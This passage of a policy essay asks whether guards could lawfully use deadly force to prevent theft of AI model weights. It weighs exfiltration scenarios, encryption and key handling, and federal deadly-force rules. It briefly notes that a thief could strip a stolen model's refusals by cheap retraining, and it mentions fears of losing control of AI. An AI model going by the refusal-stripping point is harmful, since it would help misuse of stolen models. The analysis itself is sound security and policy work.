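The owner has many chances to stop the researcher without violence. RAND recommends removing or disabling USB ports and banning personal devices near the weights. The SL5 draft requires at least two authorized people to be present in a secure area at all times, so the researcher would need either a helper or a colleague who ignores him for the half hour it takes to fill the drive. Every entrance and exit has a vestibule with two interlocking doors. If an alarm goes off while he is between them, the guard can hold him there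 by leaving both doors shut.

The thief might still get out, perhaps because someone has propped open an emergency exit. The guard should then chase him, and there is a little time, because uploading 2 terabytes from a car over a mobile connection of 50 megabits per second would take more than three and a half days. But he could fill a second drive in about half an hour, whereas a plutonium thief could hide what he stole but not copy it. The police would therefore have to catch him soon and then check every device he had with him.

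An engineer can also leave with valuable knowledge without carrying a drive. RAND points out that a model's architecture is small enough to memorize. In a 2026 report, RAND extends its security levels to algorithmic insights, the ideas behind building and training a model, and identifies 44 ways to attack them. A rival state might value those insights more than one set of weights, but nobody suggests that guards should use deadly force against an engineer who leaves knowing them.

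### An armed raid on a data center

Armed men have raided data centers before. RAND cites a break-in at a Chicago facility, the fourth there in two years, in which attackers incapacitated the guard and stole thousands of dollars' worth of server equipment. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers forced their way into data centers across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint.

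Guards may shoot raiders who threaten them with guns, so a property exception would matter only for someone like an unarmed accomplice wheeling a server out to a van. Shooting him might keep the server in the building.

Unlike a plutonium plant, a company with another copy of its weights elsewhere can destroy the copy the raiders are about to take and lose almost nothing. The fastest way is to keep the weights encrypted and erase the key. The SL5 draft suggests that chips could erase sensitive data automatically when they detect tampering. The accomplice would then be stealing only expensive electronics, and the ordinary rule against killing a thief to save property would apply to him, as it does to a man stealing a truckload of gold.

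This option isn't yet dependable. Chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, so the weights are readable while the model is running. Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of today's commercial AI chips do not design their security features to withstand physical attack. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also warns that current protections were not built for sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries, and proposes storing the weights and doing all the computing inside a sealed device. RAND adds that encryption alone can't stop someone who gets physical access, because he can leave a hidden device behind and wait for an authorized user to type in a password. A guard who keeps raiders away from the machines therefore also protects the weights on machines they would have left behind.

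The two main documents treat guards differently. RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL5 calls for "multiple armed guards" at all times, along with digital security systems. The SL5 draft mentions guards in a quotation from federal guidance, as people who might operate vestibule doors, but does not say whether they should be armed or when they may use force. It does require someone to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is accessible in the room, or within 15 minutes if the room is empty and the material is locked in approved containers.

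In five minutes, raiders could copy 300 gigabytes to a fast portable drive, more than the whole compressed model in the table of transfer times. They could also pull out the storage drives and leave. The vestibules, encryption and erasable keys have to protect the weights until the responders arrive, and the draft does not specify what the responders may do then. State law would determine what a private company's own guards in the United States may do, because neither federal property exception covers them.

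RAND thinks a foreign army could seize a data center without too much difficulty, though the retaliation could be enormous. A few guards with rifles would probably lose that fight, and it would be much better to use the remaining time to erase the encryption keys.

### A courier robbed of encrypted media

Suppose a courier is carrying a model on a drive between two enclaves, as the SL5 draft allows, and an unarmed thief grabs the drive at a gas station and runs. A guard traveling with the courier could shoot the thief and recover the drive. But if the company has encrypted the drive properly and sent the key by another route, or not sent it at all, the thief can't read the data. Nobody knows a practical way to break modern 256-bit encryption by trying keys.

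The company can then make the theft harmless after it has happened by destroying every copy of the key. It still has the original weights and can send them again with a new key. The owner of a hijacked plutonium shipment has no similar option, because the stolen material stays as useful to a bomb-maker as it was in the truck.

How well encryption protects the weights depends on how carefully the company handles its keys. A courier who carries the password on a note in his wallet is in effect carrying the weights in readable form. A state could also keep a stolen drive and try to steal the key later, so leaving old keys on a server for years would be a real risk. In both cases, changing how the company handles keys would make more sense than letting its escorts shoot thieves.

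RAND's 2024 proposal is stricter about what may leave an isolated network. Ordinary storage media taken out should have less than 1% of the capacity needed to hold the weights. The weights themselves could leave only inside a tamper-resistant device that can run the model but cannot output the file. A thief who stole the device would still have to break into its hardware, which the most capable states might be able to do. RAND knew of no existing device of this kind.

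The SL5 draft requires "appropriate physical safeguards" for the media but doesn't list them, so it leaves open whether couriers should have armed escorts. A robber could kidnap or threaten a courier to get the key, so an escort might be worthwhile just to protect the courier.

### Whether strong networks push thieves toward the door

Defenders of armed protection can reply that cutting links and withholding keys offer less protection than these cases suggest. If a state's hackers can no longer copy the weights over a network, they may bribe a researcher or send burglars. RAND notes that capable attackers can anonymously hire local criminals to break into a building at almost no risk to themselves. As network defenses improve, a stolen copy is more likely to be carried out of the building, and a guard may be the last person able to stop it.

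Research on network defenses supports part of this reply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a way to detect a hacked server that smuggles weights out in its answers, and explicitly assumes that nobody physically steals the device holding the model. That assumption is reasonable for a technical paper, but a real attacker could steal the device.

The reply is most persuasive for the next few years. A company can cap its outbound traffic fairly quickly, but Thiergart and colleagues say that secure chips take years to develop and that companies need to involve the manufacturers early. In the meantime, a site could have a network that leaks almost nothing but servers from which anyone with a screwdriver and some expertise could extract the weights. If a man left such a site with a drive that the guards knew held readable weights, and they couldn't catch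 him, shooting him could prevent a loss that nothing else would, as it could with plutonium.

Stopping one thief keeps the weights secure only if the owner has secured every other copy and every other route to them, and few owners have. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* finds that AI data centers are not on track to be secure against advanced state attackers. If a hacker could take the same weights next week, killing a man over a drive might gain the owner a week. Such an owner also has not tried milder methods seriously enough to justify a shooting. An owner who has will usually have locked doors, disabled ports and encrypted drives, so the guard will have very few occasions to fire.

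Thieves who can't get through a strong network also have alternatives to burglary. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three US agencies said six AI firms based in China had extracted capabilities from leading American models by distillation. A developer distills someone else's model by asking it a very large number of questions and training a new model on the answers. The copy is usually imperfect, but the firms did not need the weights or an insider, and more guards at the data centers would not have stopped them.

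## Whether a capable enough model could count as dangerous property

Suppose a man is running for the exit with a drive that holds a model's readable weights, and the owner has secured every other copy. Whether a guard should be allowed to shoot him depends on what someone else could do with the weights. No published federal rule on deadly force mentions model weights. The Defense Department's definitions of assets vital to national security and inherently dangerous property come closest to a legal test. Under both, the theft must create an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm. A vital asset must also matter to a national defense mission.

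Some models could probably meet the requirement about a defense mission. It is much harder to show that a stolen model puts anyone's life in imminent danger, and the abilities governments most want to keep from their rivals are not the ones most likely to kill people.

### Designation and the defense mission

The President could designate a model's weights fairly easily, since the Department of Defense allows designation of property that belongs to someone else. But the directive's glossary defines "DoD property" as real property, meaning land and buildings. This can't have been meant to limit vital assets, because the directive gives nuclear weapons as an example, but a lawyer for a dead thief's family might still use the definition to argue that a file is not property at all. The President could avoid that argument by designating the server room instead, since the examples also include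 restricted areas containing "strategic operational assets".

The President would also have to find that the theft would seriously jeopardize a defense mission. Since copying leaves the military with its own model, any harm must come from what the thief learns or gains. The thief could study the weights to find inputs that make the model fail, which would matter if troops relied on it, or use the model to catch up with the military.

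*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, gives an example of how much it might matter if a rival caught up. In its scenario, AI has made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, so the ten years to 2040 bring a century's worth of progress. That progress could make missile submarines easier to find, and they deter attack only because they are so hard to find. A rival that stole such a model could put American submarines at risk years earlier than it otherwise would. The theft would clearly jeopardize a defense mission, but it would put nobody in imminent danger that day, so the model would meet only half of the definition.

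Sabotage fits the definition better than theft does. According to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, researchers at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, are developing AI for threat detection and decision support in nuclear command and control. If officers came to rely on a model when judging whether a missile warning is real, someone who secretly altered its weights could endanger a mission and many lives at once. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to ensure that no adversary can disable or secretly modify AI that troops depend on. A guard who caught someone altering such a model would have a better case for shooting than one who caught someone copying it. Even then, switching the system off and restoring a clean copy would usually be enough.

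### Imminent danger and unauthorized hands

A delay between the theft and the harm does not keep model weights from counting as dangerous property, since the Defense Department treats stolen plutonium as an imminent threat. Whether they count depends on how much a thief would still have to do to cause harm and how likely he would be to fail.

A thief who wanted to use a stolen model for a biological attack would have to get it running, obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the result. Plutonium is the hardest part of a nuclear bomb to get, but the expertise a model supplies may or may not be the hardest part of a biological attack for a particular group. The theft adds little to what a group can do if it already has a good microbiologist.

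A cyberattack leaves less for the thief to do, because a model working as an agent can find and exploit weaknesses itself. Most cyberattacks cost money or expose secrets, but some can kill people by shutting down a hospital or a water plant. A model that could reliably carry out such deadly attacks would be a much stronger candidate for dangerous property than one that was only good at stealing passwords.

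Under the definition, whether property is inherently dangerous also depends on what would happen if an "unauthorized individual" had it. Rifles are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, but a burglar can't use a model's weights without expensive chips. Few people could make a bomb from plutonium either, so the definition presumably covers property that a thief could sell to someone able to use it.

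The most likely buyer or thief of the best models is a foreign state. A state that already has weapons scientists and hackers would gain little from a model that coaches novices, though it might gain a great deal of economic and military power from one that speeds up research. A small terrorist cell would gain more ability to kill, but it is much less likely to get the weights. The worst case may be that a state steals the weights and then loses control of its copy, which would give access to people who could never have stolen them.

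### Stolen weights and a stolen germ

The Defense Department lists biological select agents and toxins as inherently dangerous property. A stolen germ is the best comparison for anyone who wants to add model weights to the list, because a thief can grow a large culture of bacteria from a trace, much as he can copy a file. Recovering the vial later may not end the danger.

But a pathogen can infect people without anyone's help, so a thief who drops the vial on a train may start an outbreak he never wanted. Dropping a drive that holds a model does no harm by itself, because the model can only help someone who then has to act, and that person may fail or change his mind.

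The difference is smaller than it looks, because many germs are hard to use as weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that later released nerve gas in Tokyo, sprayed anthrax bacteria from its building there in 1993 and killed nobody, partly because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. A good adviser might have caught the mistake, so expertise could help a group like that more than another vial of bacteria would.

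The genetic sequence of a virus may be a closer comparison. Scientists published the smallpox genome in the 1990s, and guards have no right to shoot people for downloading it, because the file infects nobody and very few people could make a virus from it. Model weights are more dangerous than a sequence because a thief can use the model to get answers and correct mistakes. They are less dangerous than a vial of the virus, but the gap narrows as models improve. It would be narrower still for a model that could run an automated laboratory by itself, because the thief would have to do much less.

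### What the developers' thresholds measure

AI developers have had to decide for themselves when a model becomes dangerous. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stricter safeguards apply. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas:

| Area | High | Critical | Main harm |
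|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human help | Deaths |
| Cyberattack | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits important flaws | Finds and exploits serious flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | Money, secrets and disruption, with deaths if an attack stops something like a hospital |
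| AI research | Helps as much as giving every researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research | Strategic advantage, and possibly loss of control |

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A developer has good reason to guard against both, but only the deaths and injuries would count under the Defense Department's definitions. A model that could empty every bank account in the country would be treated much like the truckload of gold, unless the chaos also put lives in imminent danger.

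A developer may also apply a threshold's safeguards as a precaution, without having found that the model is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened security for its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for helping people with basic scientific training make weapons. That possibility was a good reason to tighten security, but it is a poor reason to kill someone to prevent a theft.

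The tightest security goes to models that could do AI research. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommended an especially high level of security for them. Thiergart and colleagues give an AI company close to fully automating its research as a primary use case for their SL5 draft, and they attribute foreign states' interest mainly to economic potential and geopolitics. These are strong reasons to spend money on security, but they repeat the strategic-value argument, which the Defense Department no longer accepts on its own as a justification for deadly force.

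Some researchers fear that automated AI research could end with people losing control of AI altogether, which would endanger everyone. If they are right, a theft could add to the danger by creating a second, more reckless developer. But the danger would also exist at the company that built the model, so it is at least as strong a reason to restrain the company as to shoot the thief.

### Evidence of how much models help

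The best direct evidence on whether AI helps people make biological weapons is a randomized trial published in February 2026 by the research group Active Site. During the summer of 2025, the trial's 153 novices tried laboratory tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic material. About half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the others had only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, so the models made no clear difference to the completion rate.

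The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of uncertainty included the possibility of no benefit. Models have also improved a lot since mid-2025, and a novice with no deadline might do better than the trial's participants.

Written tests had suggested a greater danger than the trial did. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Both findings can be true, because someone who has the right answer may still fail to keep cells alive. The trial is better evidence for deciding whether a guard may shoot, because it tested whether people could do the laboratory work.

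The evidence is stronger for cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with hacking abilities so advanced that it prompted a new White House policy, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). This supports the second row of the table, where deaths are possible but not usually the main harm.

### The executive order on covered models

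The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, directed officials to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.

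Covered status does not make a model a vital asset. Only the President can designate a vital asset, and the NSA director's decision on whether a model is covered concerns its cyber ability rather than danger to life. The White House did not mention guards or deadly force in the order, and it expressly ruled out using the section on covered models to create mandatory licensing. A President who wanted to designate a model's weights could use the classified test results as evidence, but would still have to make the two findings about a defense mission and human life.

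The government soon went further than the order. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12 to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. Fable 5 had been public for three days. The Center for American Progress argues that the voluntary framework has in effect become a licensing system. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted in mid-October that they still had not published it and that it was unclear which models it covered.

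*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, describes these steps as moving the question of who may use AI from open politics into national security. That shift makes a future designation easier to imagine, but it does not make the legal case for one much stronger, because a government can restrict exports of many things that its guards may not kill to protect.

### The open-weight lag

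Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that these open-weight models trailed the best ones by about three months on average. If that continues, someone who steals a leading model's weights gets only a short head start over the public, whereas plutonium would still be hard for others to obtain months after a theft.

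Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that a group with a dangerous model has a 1 percent chance each month of using it to kill many people. If anyone can download an equally dangerous model six months later, the theft adds only the risk from those six months:

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06, or about 6 percent

If the gap is two years, the theft adds much more:

1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.21, or about 21 percent

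Once freely downloadable models catch up with the secret one, the group could get an equivalent model without stealing anything, and so could every other group. If a government let guards kill a thief to keep a model secret, then let anyone download its equal a few months later, the killing would have achieved very little.

However, a few months can be valuable if defenders use them. The White House order offers some defenders early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure. For a software flaw, 30 days may be enough to write and distribute a fix. Vaccines and hospital capacity take much longer, so a short delay helps less against a biological attack.

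The three-month average may also understate the gap for the most dangerous abilities. Developers of open models might leave hazardous biology out of the training data, or governments might forbid them to publish models above some threshold. If the ban worked, a stolen copy could stay uniquely dangerous for years. The case for protecting weights with deadly force would then be much stronger, but it would depend on the government first restricting the models that people can legally download.

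### Safeguards that do not bind a thief

The public already uses models that developers treat as potentially dangerous, but it does so through services that the developers control, so the models' weights could still be dangerous property. When someone asked Fable 5 a disallowed question, the system passed it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, or gave no answer, according to Paul, Weiss. A thief with Fable 5's weights could run the model without that system. If the model itself refused to answer, he could probably train the refusals away at a small fraction of the original training cost.

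RAND similarly warned in its 2024 report that stolen weights give an attacker an almost unrestrained ability to misuse a model. A model's safe public release is therefore weak evidence that theft of its weights would do little harm. Anyone considering a designation should look at tests of the model with its safeguards removed.

Whoever steals a model can strip its safeguards, which makes the theft more dangerous, but mostly until a comparable open-weight model is available. After that, people can strip the safeguards from the open model instead.

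### Who would be allowed to shoot

Presidential designation would probably be the quickest way to create a property exception for model weights. It would let the Defense Department's armed personnel, and perhaps contractors whose agreements with the department adopt its rules, use deadly force to prevent the theft. It would not cover an AI company's own guards, who are the people most likely to confront a thief. To protect a private data center this way, the President would have to send department personnel there, and the Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of troops to enforce civilian law.

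Calling a model's weights inherently dangerous property would not require a presidential decision, but it would require a commander on the scene. That could work on a military base, but a private data center has no such commander.

CSIS recommends that the government designate frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure so that they get more help against hackers. That designation would not trigger the Defense Department's infrastructure clause, which requires a separate presidential finding and does not cover theft.

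The Energy Department could instead add model weights to Part 1047, with a capability threshold in place of a number of grams. The Atomic Energy Act lets the department's contractor guards carry guns to protect property under the government's jurisdiction at federal facilities, so a new clause would probably cover weights at a national laboratory but not at a commercial data center. The threshold would need constant revision because a model that was uniquely dangerous in January might be ordinary by December, whereas two kilograms of plutonium are as dangerous now as they were in 1985. It would also be odd to let guards shoot someone for stealing weights that might help make a deadly germ when Part 1047 has no such clause for the germ itself.

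Only Congress could clearly give a company's own guards the right to use deadly force to stop the theft of model weights, and it has been cautious about granting such a right even for nuclear plants. In 2005 it let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorize private guards to carry weapons that state law would otherwise forbid. This solved the old problem of outgunned guards without giving them a general right to shoot thieves. One advantage of a law on model weights is that legislators would have to defend it in public. The law would still have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment wherever the guards acted for the government.

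The executive branch may already have considered some of this in secret. The White House, in its June 2026 memorandum, told agencies to offer willing companies help with personnel vetting and the physical security of data centers. It also ordered a classified annex within 90 days. The public part does not mention deadly force, and nothing public indicates that the annex does.

### The weights at Los Alamos

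In May 2025, according to *The classified frontier* (2026), an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security officers, brought locked metal briefcases to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The cases held the weights of o3, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model. The weights had to be delivered by hand because the laboratory's Venado supercomputer is on a classified network with no outside connection. In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 for national security research and that researchers from the other nuclear weapons laboratories shared the machine.

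Suppose an unarmed employee had picked up one of the briefcases and run. Los Alamos belongs to the Energy Department, so its guards follow Part 1047, which does not let them shoot someone merely for stealing weights, classified or not. A presidential designation under the Defense Department's directive would not have changed this, because that directive does not cover Energy Department guards.

If the same thing had happened on a military base, o3 would still not have met either of the Defense Department's definitions. The theft would not have stopped the research, because OpenAI could have sent another briefcase. OpenAI had also concluded in April 2025 that o3 did not reach its High threshold in any of the three areas. In August 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which came close to o4-mini, a smaller model released alongside o3, on standard reasoning tests. The armed officers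 made sense as protection for the courier and for a valuable secret, but the secret soon lost its value. By late 2026, anyone could download models that were better than o3.

A newer model could be a much harder case. Suppose the briefcase holds the unencrypted weights of a model that tests have shown can guide a novice through making a germ capable of starting a pandemic, and no comparable model will be public for years. If a thief with plausible buyers were about to escape with it, the threat to life would be about as imminent as with a can of plutonium, and a commander could reasonably call the drive inherently dangerous property. The 2026 trial found no sign that the models of mid-2025 were close to that level, but it can't settle the question for later ones.

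A laboratory could also make a model more sensitive by training it further on nuclear weapons data, because a thief might then be able to extract classified design information from the weights. CSIS warns that putting commercial AI close to nuclear work could make an attempt to steal company secrets look like spying on nuclear weapons. A guard at Los Alamos could make the same mistake and shoot a man with a drive who only wanted to sell the model to a competitor.

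A model stored at a national laboratory is not necessarily dangerous. In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced a program to produce open-weight models for science, which anyone will be able to use, including the national laboratories. A rule that covered all the weights at a laboratory would let guards use deadly force to stop the theft of weights that the department was giving to the public.

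### Whether anyone has proposed it

Nobody appears to have publicly proposed letting guards kill someone solely to stop the theft of model weights. Several writers have come fairly close by comparing AI companies to nuclear or military projects. In *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner complains that the companies compare their security with startups' rather than with that of "key national defense projects". A 2025 article in *War on the Rocks* argues for military-grade security and cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI on attacks that could paralyze a data center for less than $20,000. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls for oversight modeled on the nuclear chain of command, so that no one person could control the most powerful systems.

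AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the secure rooms that governments use for their most sensitive secrets, where armed guards control who enters and leaves, and suggests that a national AI project would need even more security. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, lists armed break-ins and military takeovers among the threats. None of this requires a right to use deadly force beyond the ordinary right to defend people.

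The best-known call for violence against a data center is a 2023 essay for Time, in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. He wanted to enforce an international ban on training very powerful models, not to protect a company's model from theft.
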